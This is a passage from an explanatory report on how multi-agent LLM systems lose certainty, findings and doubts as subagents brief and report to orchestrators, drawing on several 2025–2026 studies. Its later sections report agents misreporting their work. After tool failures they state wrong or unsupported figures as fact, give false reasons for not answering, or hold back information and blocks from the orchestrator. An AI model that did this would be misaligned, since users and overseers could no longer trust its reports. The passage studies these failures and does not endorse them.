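Ghafouri and Ferrara's second study suggests that relays are only partly like rumours, to which people often compare them, in which guesses harden into facts as they spread. They wrote ten texts of 55 to 60 words about artificial sweeteners and weight, designed to make the same points with different degrees of confidence. In the most hedged version the link with weight was "speculative", and in the most assertive weight loss was a "biological certainty". The texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 (fully hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain).

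After 100 relays, the texts' scores for how sure they sounded had all settled near 4.4. The hedged texts had become firmer, by 0.51 to 1.78 points, and the assertive ones softer, by 1.29 to 2.60 points. The gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 4.81 to 0.60.

This is worse for an orchestrator than a steady drift towards confidence. If every relay added two points, an orchestrator that knew this could subtract them and recover the original scores, but it cannot do that when everything arrives at 4.4. Suppose one subagent confirmed a supplier's certificate on the official register, and another found only a directory entry for a second supplier. If both reports reach the manager as "records indicate that the supplier is certified", the manager has lost both the confirmation and the doubt, and cannot tell which supplier to check.

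The relayed texts still differed slightly according to how assertive they had been at the start. Those that began hedged ended at 4.29 on average, and those that began assertive ended at 4.54. Ghafouri and Ferrara put the remaining gap between the more hedged and more assertive halves of the set at 0.45 standard deviations. If the scores in each half follow a bell curve, a reader given one relayed text from each could identify the originally more assertive one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

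Models also moved certainty in both directions in the single rewrites, though they raised it more often than they lowered it. Belem and colleagues split their scientific sentences by how certain the originals were. Four of their five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences, and lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

In Ghafouri and Ferrara's study, assertive texts lost more certainty than hedged texts gained, but the assertive texts were extreme. One described questioning the power of sweeteners as "pure delusion", which scientists and subagents are unlikely to write. With more ordinary material, the usual error is probably to make shaky claims sound firmer.

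Because models both raise and lower certainty, the average shift can hide changes to individual claims. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the certainty of the original. With these instructions, increases and decreases in certainty roughly balanced, but the models still changed the certainty of about 40% of the sentences. A developer who checked only the average would conclude that the problem had gone away, while the orchestrator still could not rely on the wording of any single claim.

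Disagreement between sources also faded. In a third study, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with a balanced text that gave three views on how organisations should handle personal data. The text attributed each view to people who held it and acknowledged that every approach has drawbacks. After 100 relays, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained. Language that weighed one consideration against another fell by 63%, and only 59% of the final texts still acknowledged a trade-off.

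Frameworks replaced the views. Words such as "pillars" and "dimensions" became 74% more common, and some final texts had numbered lists that the original didn't have. The relayed texts took sides only slightly more than the original did, so a reader checking for bias would find little. In the supplier case, the conflict the subagent reported between an expired certificate and a directory entry could become a list of "certification considerations", with no sign that the two sources contradict each other.

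These numbers may not apply directly to working systems, because all three studies used one model, one instruction and short texts. The second also used a single topic, which the model had probably read a lot about. Gemini may have shifted the texts towards what it had learned about sweeteners, which it could not do with a supplier's private records. Belem and colleagues tested a version of this idea and found no meaningful link between a model's own belief in a claim and how it changed the claim's certainty. But they found smaller shifts in radiology sentences, where the model could not have known the patient.

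The chains were also about 25 times as long as the longest that Claude Code allows by default. In the second study, Ghafouri and Ferrara scored the texts at the start and then after every tenth relay, so they did not measure how far the texts had converged after two relays or four. The study is good evidence of the direction in which this model's relays change a text, but weak evidence of how much a real hand-off changes it.

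### When the instruction asks for everything

Telling a model to share "the important parts" encourages it to leave things out. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026), each agent instead had to reissue the complete message. Each message was a brief containing twelve facts, such as who owned a job, the deadline, the budget and what the team must not do. The agents passed each brief along six times, in one of five formats ranging from free prose to strictly structured data.

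DeepSeek-v4-flash, a strong model, kept at least 97.3% of the facts after six relays in every format. It lost none when it wrote in ordinary prose and was told to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. When Zeng also had the agents reason at each step about which item was most urgent and why, the share of facts that survived changed by less than two percentage points.

A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept only 61% to 82%, depending on the format. The format also affected where it lost the most. With strictly structured data, it lost many facts at the first step, when it had to convert the prose, but it lost little more after that if the data had a fixed set of labelled fields. This matters to builders who use cheap models for routine relays, because the weakest agent in the chain can lose information that the others preserved.

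Chains of relays don't inevitably lose information. The loss depends on what the instruction asks for and how capable the model is. These results are limited evidence about whether relays preserve doubt, for two reasons. The briefs contained facts, and Zeng did not test whether relays preserve "probably" as well as they preserve a deadline. The agents also didn't need to shorten anything, whereas a subagent's report has to be short. Zeng acknowledges that hand-offs meant to compress are a different task.

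Still, some caveats are facts. An agent told to pass on every fact has a clear reason to include "The register did not load", because it records an event. In "The supplier is probably certified", the doubt depends on one adverb, which a paraphrase can easily replace. A subagent may therefore make its doubt more likely to survive by reporting the event behind it, though this is an inference from Zeng's results that the experiment did not measure.

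### What each extra tier costs

If relays lose findings, how many should a builder expect to lose by adding another level of agents? A formula by He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, gives an estimate:

$$Y = C^k \mu^{k-1} N^{1-\delta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of separate findings that the agents discover, and $Y$ is the number expected to reach the final answer. The number of tiers is $k$, which is 1 for a single agent and 2 for an orchestrator with one layer of subagents. The other three symbols describe how agents lose things:

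- $C$ is the chance that a finding survives one summary when it has no competition. He estimates it at 0.571.
- $\delta$ describes crowding, or how quickly a finding's chances fall as an agent takes in more of them. The estimate is 0.34, and a value of 0 would mean that crowding does no harm.
- $\mu$ is the chance that a subagent does what its brief was meant to ask for. The estimate is 0.939, so about one brief in sixteen goes wrong. It appears $k-1$ times because an agent working alone writes no briefs.

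The formula assumes that an agent with $b$ findings keeps each one with probability $C b^{-\delta}$. A single agent with all 100 findings in its context keeps each with probability $0.571 \times 100^{-0.34} = 0.119$, so it keeps about 11.9 of them.

If an orchestrator divides the work among ten subagents and each finds ten things, a subagent keeps each finding with probability $0.571 \times 10^{-0.34} = 0.261$, more than twice the single agent's rate. Builders hope to gain this advantage from smaller contexts. But each finding must also get through the orchestrator's summary, which again keeps it with probability 0.261. The chance of surviving both is 0.068, or 0.064 after allowing for misunderstood briefs, so about 6.4 of the 100 findings survive. With three tiers, about 3.4 survive.

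Splitting the work into smaller contexts does not reduce the total loss from crowding, because the crowding factor applies twice. The factor is 0.457 for ten findings, and $0.457 \times 0.457$ is 0.209, the same as the factor for 100 findings at once. Splitting also adds one more summary and one more brief, so each extra tier multiplies the yield by $C\mu$, which is 0.536, however many findings there are.

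Both $C$ and $\delta$ come from 600 recorded runs of a research agent, and $C$ needs the most care. It was measured by checking whether the agent's next turn after a search named a result's address or the distinctive words of its title. The agent did so after 57.1% of the 550 searches that returned only one result. This is very different from a subagent deciding whether to mention an expired certificate. A search result may be useless, and an agent that sensibly ignores it still counts as losing a finding. The agent may also return to the result later, which this check would miss. Applying $C$ to reports between agents is an inference, and applying it to the caveats in those reports is a further one.

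For $\delta$, He used the same runs to see which sources the agent eventually opened. The agent was less likely to ever open a source that arrived when it already had many others. The estimate of $\mu$ comes from MAST-Data, a public collection of annotated multi-agent runs, and is based mostly on one system's runs.

The search data also fit the formula imperfectly. Whether a search returned 5 results or about 41, the agent named roughly a third of them in its next turn. If agents kept a third of whatever they took in, a single agent would deliver 33 findings out of 100 and a two-tier system about 10. The single agent still delivers more, but both numbers are quite different from before, and the second tier causes a larger loss. He acknowledges that one curve does not describe both what an agent names immediately and what it eventually uses.

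Comparison with Zeng's chains shows that the loss of findings depends heavily on the task. If an agent chain lost findings at the rate implied by $C$ alone, it would have 3.5% of its facts left after six relays, whereas Zeng's strong model had at least 97.3%. $C$ measures what agents mentioned when nobody had told them to mention everything, while Zeng measured what they could repeat when that was the whole job. Most subagent reports probably fall between the two.

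He's formula allows for this. If agents can summarise small batches almost without loss, splitting the work into batches of that size no longer does much harm. The estimates of 6.4 and 3.4 are best read as the effect of extra tiers when nobody has told the agents what to keep.

Two tiers of agents can be cheaper than one on large jobs, because the cost of one long context grows faster than the amount of work, so He does not conclude that builders should always use a single agent. By He's estimate, two tiers deliver more than one for the same spending once a job involves about 400 findings.

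The main argument for tiers is that they reduce the number of errors that enter the orchestrator's context. A subagent's context is discarded when it finishes, but the orchestrator's lasts for the whole task, so a false statement in it can influence everything that follows. A single agent takes in all 100 findings. With two tiers the orchestrator takes in only ten reports, and with three it takes in four or five. The table uses an illustrative error rate of 2% per item.

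| Tiers | Findings that survive | Items in the lasting context | Chance that every item is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 100 | 13% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 10 | 82% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 91% |

Multiplying the number of surviving findings by the chance of a clean context gives 1.6 for one tier, 5.2 for two and 3.1 for three, so two tiers score best. In the calculation by He, two or three tiers work best for most realistic jobs. Builders rarely use more than two in practice. Among 7,244 recorded sessions of Claude Code and Codex, 7.8% started a subagent, and none of those subagents started another.

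He accepts that this calculation underrates single agents, because it counts a task as failed if one item is wrong. It also overrates subagents, because the 82% assumes that a report based on ten findings is as likely to be correct as a single finding. If subagents pass on every error they take in, the chance that all ten reports are correct falls to 13%, the same as for one agent.

Zeng gives some reason to expect relays to pass errors on. In a test with the small model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway along the chain. The wrong name was still there three relays later in 83% to 100% of the chains, about as often as a correct name survived.

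Whether an extra tier protects the orchestrator therefore depends on what the subagent leaves out. In the supplier case, leaving out the trade directory's doubtful listing would keep a bad source away from the orchestrator. Leaving out the expiry date would shorten the report just as much, but the orchestrator would then read that the supplier is "certified" without the one fact that could show that this is wrong.

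## Questions agents leave unasked and facts they leave unsaid

Some uncertainty is lost before any relay can distort it, because no agent writes it down. In the supplier example, part of the problem starts when the brief omits the manager's remark about lapsed certificates. The subagent could still ask the orchestrator whether the expiry date matters, or mention the date in its report in case someone needs it. If it does neither, the doubt never appears in a message, and agents further up cannot recover it by summarising carefully.

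### What the brief leaves out

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models work out what each subagent needs to know. Each of its 110 scenarios describes a job and a team of two to six agents, and supplies 7 to 13 pieces of information in shuffled order. In one task, the model lists which pieces each agent needs, and in the other it writes the agents' briefs. One piece is always a distractor, such as advice on formatting prompts, which helps the model write the briefs but is of no use to the agents reading them.

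The manager's remark corresponds to what Sun and colleagues call shared background, a description of the problem that several agents need. In the listing task, models failed to give this background to an agent that needed it in 12.1% to 44.9% of cases on average across 27 models, depending on that agent's role and how the team was organised. The rate was highest for the reviewer in a team with a dispatcher and a coder, while the coder in the same team went without it in 16% of cases.

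Reviewers fared worse than the agents whose work they reviewed in nine of the ten team designs. Sun and colleagues suggest that models associate background with the role whose task looks most closely related to it, and overlook the other roles that need it. A reviewer is supposed to find problems, but one that hasn't been told the manager's rule has no reason to object to an expired certificate.

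The models' results differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table lists how much of the needed information each of five models included and how often each got a whole scenario exactly right.

| Model | Needed pieces included, listing | Needed pieces included, written briefs | Scenarios with no mistakes, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.2% | 92.8% | 62.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.6% | 93.9% | 31.4% |
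| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.4% | 57.6% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.8% | 63.9% | 21.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.3% | 94.2% | 13.9% |

The last column overstates the problem of lost uncertainty, because it counts a scenario as a failure if the model makes any mistake, including giving an agent something it doesn't need. Opus 4.8 included about as much of the needed information as GPT-5.5, but in the listing task it handed out the distractor 73 times per 100 scenarios, compared with about twice for GPT-5.5. Extra information can do harm, for instance when a coder receives the private tests that a reviewer will use to judge its work. But a subagent can still notice that a date matters when it has too much background, which it can't do when it has too little.

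Sonnet 5 could list what each agent needed to know, but more than 40% of those items were scored as missing from the briefs it wrote. Some may have been paraphrased, which the scoring software can miss because it looks for each item's distinctive words. But the software's scores matched human labels on 99.4% of 716 samples, so paraphrasing probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

One scenario includes an instruction that the working agents should end each turn by reporting any difficulties and open questions. All four agents need this instruction, and if the orchestrator leaves it out of an agent's brief, that agent isn't asked to report its doubts. Sun and colleagues don't say how often models dropped this instruction.

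More thinking didn't reliably help. On 30 of the scenarios, GPT-5.5 wrote flawless briefs 63% of the time at medium reasoning effort and 53% at both low and high effort. Three smaller models did no better when they first wrote private notes on which agent needed what and why. A simpler method, copying the human's request word for word into every brief, might work better. It would have preserved the manager's remark and added only a few dozen tokens per subagent, but the researchers didn't test it. They also didn't run any subagents, so the results don't show how often a subagent would notice the gap and ask.

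### How often agents fail to ask

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on that. It introduces a taxonomy of failures called MAST and annotates the 1,642 traces in MAST-Data, the source of He's estimate of how often briefs go wrong.

Six experts read 150 traces from five multi-agent frameworks without a preset list of failures to look for. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and the experts described what went wrong in them until they stopped finding new kinds of failure. Three annotators then labelled small batches of traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions of the failure types. After three rounds they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When people applied the finished taxonomy to two further frameworks,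 kappa was 0.79.

OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. Its labels agreed with human labels with a kappa of 0.77, and it found 77% of the failures that humans had marked. The traces come from seven frameworks running models from the GPT-4, Claude, Qwen and CodeLlama families on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks.

| Category | Failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
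| System design | Breaking the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| System design | Stepping outside an assigned role | 1.5% |
| System design | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| System design | Losing recent conversation history | 2.8% |
| System design | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| Between agents | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
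| Between agents | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| Between agents | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Between agents | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Between agents | Acting against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| Verification | Checking nothing, or only part of the result | 8.2% |
| Verification | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

The 6.8% figure for agents that should have asked and didn't must be a share of all the failures recorded, not a share of runs. Cemri and colleagues describe the percentages as the prevalence of each failure across 1,642 traces, which suggests a share of runs. But the 14 figures add up to 100%, although one trace can contain several failures. The paper's counts also contradict that reading. If 15.7% of all traces contained repeated steps, there would be about 258 such traces, yet 400 traces from two open-weight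 model families already include 327.

Those 400 traces are more useful for estimating the share of runs affected. An agent failed to ask for clarification in 36 of them, or 9%. The rate varied widely by model, from 5 in 200 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to 31 in 200 for the much weaker CodeLlama-7b. Better models may ask more often, or they may run into fewer situations where they need to.

In one trace, a user wants to give five stars to every song in their Spotify playlists. The agent in charge of Spotify asks its supervisor for an access token. The supervisor looks up the user's saved passwords, and a password is used as the token. Either agent could have noticed that a password is not an access token and asked about it. The framework's developers had told the Spotify agent to ask the supervisor for clarification whenever it needed to.

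Asking also requires someone who can answer. In another trace, a mathematics agent correctly points out that a problem about ribbon and gift bows is missing the amount of ribbon. Its partner replies with a standard message telling it to continue. The agent repeats that it needs more information and gets the same message again. MAST classifies this as a failure to recognise when to stop, but the agent also stated its doubt clearly, and the system had no way to deal with it.

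### Facts that leave no trace

Withholding information accounts for less than 1% of recorded failures, but a case that Cemri and colleagues describe suggests that this may be an undercount. In a software-repair system, a subagent called the Navigator worked out a possible fix for a bug but sent the Planner only the code it had been asked to find. The annotators could see the omission because the Navigator had written its idea down in its private reasoning. If it had considered the fix without writing it down, the trace would have looked like a routine report.

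An annotator can mark information as withheld only if it appears somewhere in the log and the annotator decides that another agent needed it. Counts made this way are especially likely to miss doubts, because an unsure subagent and a sure one can leave the same log. Even when the information is in the log, the label is uncertain, because a missing fact can look the same whether one agent withheld it, another ignored it or the software cut it from the conversation.

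In the same software-repair run, a subagent called the Executor did warn that some test output was only an example, but the Planner thanked it for running the test and treated the test as passed.

A second count differs sharply from MAST's. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) annotated the messages between agents in 824 logs and sorted the errors into four types. They labelled 29.1% of the errors as data gaps, meaning that the message lacked a detail the next agent needed. Data gaps include details the sender never thought of, whereas withholding in MAST requires the sender to have the information. Some of these gaps would appear in MAST as a failure to ask, and some might not appear at all. The true rate of unsaid doubts probably lies between the two figures, but neither study can show where.

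Cemri and colleagues also report that withholding occurs almost exclusively in failed runs, and call it a critical failure, but they have very little evidence for this. Their percentages for two frameworks match samples of 30 runs each, with one case of withholding among 20 failures in the first and one among 18 in the second. Failing to ask was no more common in failed runs than in successful ones, with two cases in each group, so these samples can't show how much damage withholding or failing to ask does.

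A bigger limitation of MAST-Data is the age of its models. The strongest are GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, several generations behind the models that now run subagents. The system designs are also dated. About 83% of the traces come from ChatDev and MetaGPT, in which agents play the staff of a software company, and AG2, which the researchers used mainly for conversations about math problems. Only 285 traces come from the four frameworks closest to an orchestrator with subagents. MAST is a useful list of failures to look for, but its percentages are a poor guide to current products.

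### Repairs that work on the team

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the frameworks by changing either the agents' instructions or how the agents were organised. In AG2, the baseline was a pair of agents solving school mathematics problems. The improved prompt added a verification step and told the agent to return "None" if a problem lacked the data to solve it. The reorganised version had a problem solver, a coder and a verifier. The verifier was told not to accept solutions based on assumed values, which is close to a ban on guessing when an agent should ask.

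With GPT-4, the new prompt raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, while the reorganisation raised it only to 85.50%, a gain that could easily be chance. With GPT-4o, both changes raised accuracy by between four and five percentage points. The new prompt changed several instructions at once, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the rules about missing information.

In ChatDev, one agent was ending conversations before the team had dealt with all the requirements. The first repair allowed only senior agents to end a conversation and added an instruction for the tester to look for unusual cases. Under the second, work went back for revision until the chief technology officer, another agent, confirmed that the reviewers were satisfied. Success on a set of 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with the first repair and to 40.6% with the second, which is only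 three and five more programs than before. On HumanEval, a standard test where the original system already scored 89.6%, the same changes raised the score to 90.3% and 91.5%.

Cemri and colleagues doubt that standardising how agents communicate, a common suggestion, is enough. The failures they saw also occurred between agents in the same framework that could write to each other in plain English. They argue that agents are bad at judging what other agents need to know. *PerspectiveGap* supports that view with newer models. The models it tested had all the information and no technical obstacle to passing it on, but most still sent some of it to the wrong agents.

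### When an agent admits it does not know

A newer taxonomy shows what can happen after an agent does speak up. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own for up to five rounds. They ran 7,300 debate tasks with open-weight models, on subjects from medicine and finance to programming. Of these, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and the taxonomy is based on the 3,211 of those that lasted more than one round.

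The model GPT-5.4-nano did most of the labelling. It summarised each failed debate and tagged what had gone wrong, and the researchers grouped similar tags and refined the categories. They then asked people who hadn't seen the taxonomy to describe the errors in 200 debates, and 93.4% of the errors described matched one of the taxonomy's detailed labels.

A debate can have several labels. Pitre and colleagues found that agents failed to correct an error in 94.9% of the debates and that the process for reaching agreement was flawed in 83.4%. Poor coordination appeared in 53%, misuse of tools or evidence in 45% and faulty reasoning in 43%. Failures of communication in the narrow sense were the least common, at 14%.

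Part of this pattern comes from how the labels were made, because the model was told that all these debates had failed. When Pitre and colleagues had it label 500 successful debates without revealing the outcome, it found at least one error in 91% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates. Failure to correct an error appeared in 37% of the successful debates and 94% of comparable failed ones, a gap that is probably too large for the change in method to explain entirely.

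The label closest to withholding, poor information sharing, applied to 29 of the 3,211 debates, or 0.9%. That is close to MAST's 0.85%, but the two aren't directly comparable because MAST's figure is a share of failures, not debates. Agents in a debate also have less to withhold, since each sees the others' answers, confidence scores and explanations, whereas an orchestrator sees only what a subagent chooses to report. Two broader labels are more informative. In 9.3% of the debates, agents ignored a relevant piece of evidence or didn't share it. In 10.8%, a moderator or supervisor provided weak oversight, which includes failing to ask the right follow-up question.

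Agents could also answer "UNKNOWN", and at least one did so in 46% of debates. About half of these answers contained reasoning that reached no conclusion. Another 37% were blank, so not every "UNKNOWN" reflected real doubt.

An agent that had not given a definite answer gave one in the following round 75% of the time on financial questions but only 11% of the time on medical ones. Pitre and colleagues call this recovery, though the definite answer could be wrong. Their measure counts both agents that found the missing fact and agents that gave in to the majority.

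Adding agents didn't solve the problem. In 37% of the failed debates with seven agents, the group never recovered a real answer after an "UNKNOWN", compared with 21% of the other failed debates. Letting agents retrieve documents helped far more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several sources. When a subagent is missing a fact, the orchestrator will often do better to send the subagent to another source than to ask more agents for their opinions.

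Pitre and colleagues also tested whether software could predict a failure one round before it began. Their predictor used only patterns in the agents' answers and confidence scores, such as how evenly the group was split and which agents had changed their answers. They tested it on 304 debates, half of which had ended correctly.

| Failure to predict | Cases caught in advance | Warnings that were correct |
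|---|---|---|
| Agreeing too early | 69% | 60% |
| Not resolving a disagreement | 70% | 52% |
| Not recovering from "UNKNOWN" | 74% | 88% |

The last failure is the easiest to predict because an agent has already said it doesn't know something. A rule that raised an alarm whenever any agent answered "UNKNOWN" caught 92% of the cases, and 74% of its warnings were correct. A developer could add this rule to a product quickly. However, it would miss a subagent that guesses "certified" when it doesn't know, and the researchers didn't test whether acting on the warnings improves the final answers.

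### A module that asks on the agents' behalf

If agents don't ask when they should, a separate program could do it for them. Lin, Yang and colleagues built one, called AgentAsk, which reads each message between two agents before the recipient gets it. It looks for the four types of error from their annotated logs:

- A data gap is a missing detail. In one case, a plan for a program looks at the first letter of a text without saying what to do if the text is empty.
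- Signal corruption is a wrong value or fact that later agents would reuse, and it was the most common type, at 36.8%. One agent takes "one quarter of the remainder" of a book to mean a quarter of the whole book, and gets 50 unread pages instead of 60.
- Referential drift, at 27.3%, occurs when a name or symbol stops meaning the same thing to everyone. An agent uses one letter for a person's scores in two different rounds and then mixes them up.
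- A capability gap, at 6.8%, means that the work has gone to an agent unsuited to it, such as an economist asked for a calculation who answers with a number of years.

At each hand-off, AgentAsk receives the current goal, the message and some recent context, and decides whether to ask a question. If not, the message goes through unchanged. If so, it chooses one of the agents, writes a short question and waits for the reply, and then the corrected message goes through. In the book example, it asks whether "one quarter" refers to what was left after Monday, and the agent redoes the calculation.

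The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-3-4B, to do this in two stages. In the first, a stronger model reviewed logged messages and marked whether each one needed a question and, if so, whom to ask and what to say. The small model learned to imitate those decisions.

Imitation alone taught it little about when to stay silent, so the second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things out and receives rewards. The central reward for each message is

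$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it asks, and sees no need to ask again} \\ -1 & \text{if it asks, and then needs to ask again} \\ 0 & \text{if it does not ask} \end{cases}$$

A penalty of $-\lambda \max(c-1, 0)$ discourages frequent questions, where $c$ is the number of recent questions and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one after the first. With $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, the model would lose nothing for one recent question and 1 point for three, enough to cancel the reward for a successful question. The model also receives a small bonus for following the required format, and a reward for the team's final result that counts for more as training goes on.

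Lin, Yang and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing frameworks whose agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and tested them on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Average scores rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. When the much larger GPT-5 asked the questions instead, they rose by 4.4 to 4.7 points. In the three frameworks with detailed cost figures, AgentAsk added 3% to 19% to the running time and 3% to 10% to the cost. GPT-5 was far more expensive. On one set of mathematics problems, it added 34% to the cost, compared with 5% for AgentAsk, and raised accuracy by a quarter of a point more.

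Almost all of AgentAsk's gain on one programming test depended on the rewards for individual messages. The framework scored 79.0% on its own and 83.6% with AgentAsk, but only 79.7% when the researchers rewarded AgentAsk solely for the team's final result. The final result apparently gives the module too little information about which of its questions were worth asking.

With AgentAsk, one question was enough for 82.5% of data gaps and 75.4% of corrupted signals, but only about half of capability gaps. A question counted as enough if the system did not then call for another. This is a weak test, because the agent's reply could have passed it without being right.

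It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from asking. Many of the sample questions, like the one about the book, contain the correction, so the receiving agent in effect gets advice from a second reader. The experiments compare different models, rewards and training methods, but none of them tests simply stating the correction, so a developer might get similar results from an ordinary reviewer.

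For the supplier case, the larger limitation is that AgentAsk's questions go to other agents, when only the person who posed the problem knows what they wanted. One sample problem is to find the combined total of 10 cups of water, 16 cups of flour and 8 teaspoons of salt. AgentAsk asks whether to convert the teaspoons to cups, and an agent decides not to and answers 34. In a test, an answer key can show whether that choice was right, but in ordinary use the human receives a number with no sign that the agent guessed.

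### Channels for asking upward

The supplier subagent has two questions. The orchestrator could answer the first, whether a lapsed certificate rules a supplier out, because the manager said at the start that it does. Only the manager knows the answer to the second, whether a supplier whose renewal is pending would be acceptable.

In Claude Code, a subagent can ask the orchestrator a question by ending its run and including the question in its report. The orchestrator can then resume the subagent with the answer, and the subagent keeps everything it has already read. For types of subagent that don't allow follow-up, the orchestrator has to start a new one with a better brief.

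A question at the end of a subagent's report gets answered only if the orchestrator notices it, because the software gives a report that ends "does an expired certificate count?" the same status as one that ends "certified". In Codex, the question may also go unanswered until the slowest subagent has finished.

Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025 so that agents from different developers could work together. An agent using it can set a task's status to "input-required", which means that it has paused and needs something from whoever sent the task. The sender replies within the same task and the work continues. Ordinary software can read that status, so a developer can keep paused tasks out of a table of finished results. But the agent still has to recognise its doubt and choose the status, and a subagent that guesses instead will report the task as completed.

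The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools and data, introduced a feature called elicitation. It lets a tool's server pause during a request and ask the user for information through the application they are using. The user can answer, decline or dismiss the question. Since the application displays the request, no orchestrator has to summarise it first. However, the question comes from the tool's server, not the subagent. A certificate register could use elicitation to request a missing registration number, but it would not need the manager's policy on expired certificates and so would not request it.

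Each question also interrupts someone, so it matters when agents ask. Suppose all five suppliers have expired certificates, a wrong guess about the manager's policy carries a penalty of 10 per supplier, and each interruption carries a penalty of 1. If each subagent asks the manager separately, the interruptions add up to 5 and could prevent a loss of 50, so asking is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong guess is above 10%. If the orchestrator collects the questions and asks once, the threshold falls to 2%. The orchestrator is unlikely to ask before delegating, because it has no reason yet to expect expired certificates. The subagents find out first, so the orchestrator can combine their questions only if they stop and report their questions before guessing.

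## Subagent errors that go unreported and claims that go unchecked

A failed step, such as the register that did not load in the supplier example, should be the easiest problem for a subagent to report. In 2026 several research groups tested whether agents report such failures. They deliberately broke tools or messages, then compared what the agents reported with what had happened.

### From a failed step to an apparent result

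Whether a model responds honestly after a tool fails depends a lot on whether the tool returns an error message. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for figures, such as an account balance, from fictional company records that it could access only through a tool. The tool never returned a usable figure. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a figure without a warning, or gave a false reason for not giving a figure, such as that the model could not look up account balances.

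When the tool returned an error, none of the responses were dishonest under the researchers' main prompt. When the tool reported success but returned an unusable figure, the model had to infer the failure, and more of its responses were dishonest: 45% when the value was blacked out, 23% when it was garbled, 19% when it was out of date and 8% when the result was empty.

Developers don't usually tell agents what to do when a tool fails. The researchers read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks, and none of them covered it. Adding one sentence that required the model to declare each retrieval OK or FAILED cut dishonest responses from 14% to under 1%.

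*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) used longer tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. The researchers planted one of nine faults in each of 2,100 runs and compared the final answers with the correct ones. The table shows results for six of the faults, averaged over four agents.

| Planted fault | Correct answer | Reported the failure or gave no result | Stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact |
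|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete but plausible data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales file. The agent added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000, when the real total was $48,750. The agent's arithmetic was right and every number came from the tool, so the answer looked well supported. Kaynar and colleagues call it silent ingestion when an agent accepts faulty data on first contact and builds on it. When a tool returned incomplete or malformed data, the agents repeated the call more than once in only 9% of runs.

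The 38.3% probably understates the problem, because in 101 of those 324 runs the fault either was never triggered or changed nothing. Stronger models did better, but even DeepSeek-V4, the most accurate of the four, stated a wrong result in 5.5% of all its runs and in 27.2% of those with incomplete data.

The researchers also told the agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Wrong results after a permission error fell from 15% to 6%, but wrong results after incomplete data stayed at about 40%. An agent that hasn't detected missing data has no reason to apply the instruction.

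A subagent can also report "no entry found" after a partial search. Suppose the register does load, but returns only the first 50 of its 120 entries, and the fourth supplier is further down. The report is true of the page the subagent received, but the orchestrator reads it as a statement about the whole register. "No entry found" can mean that a complete search had no matches, that the search covered only part of the source, or that it never ran. The orchestrator can't tell which unless the subagent reports how much of the source it searched.

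Sometimes the model never receives the error. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a bug in the software that ran its agents. When a tool call failed, the software looked for a result, found none and passed the model an empty object instead of the error message, even though the logs contained the full error twice. A model that receives an empty object can honestly report that there was nothing to find.

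### How much of the failure reaches the orchestrator

These agents worked alone. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an orchestrator with subagents. Each task asked for several separate facts, such as the release years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. In one arrangement, a single agent searched for everything. In two others, an orchestrator without a search tool could send each item to a subagent, and received only the subagent's final answer.

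Websites often blocked access. When that happened on an item, the single agent still answered correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 54% when the orchestrator had to delegate every item and 52% when it could choose to answer from memory. A single agent sees which page failed and can try another, but an orchestrator knows about the failure only if the subagent reports it. In one run, the orchestrator told a subagent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The subagent didn't report the block, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that hit the same block.

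Missing error messages may not explain the whole gap. Delegation did worse on recent facts in general, averaging 66% accuracy against 75% for a single agent. A single agent could also save searches on an easy item and use them on a harder one, while each subagent started with an allowance of two searches and three page visits.

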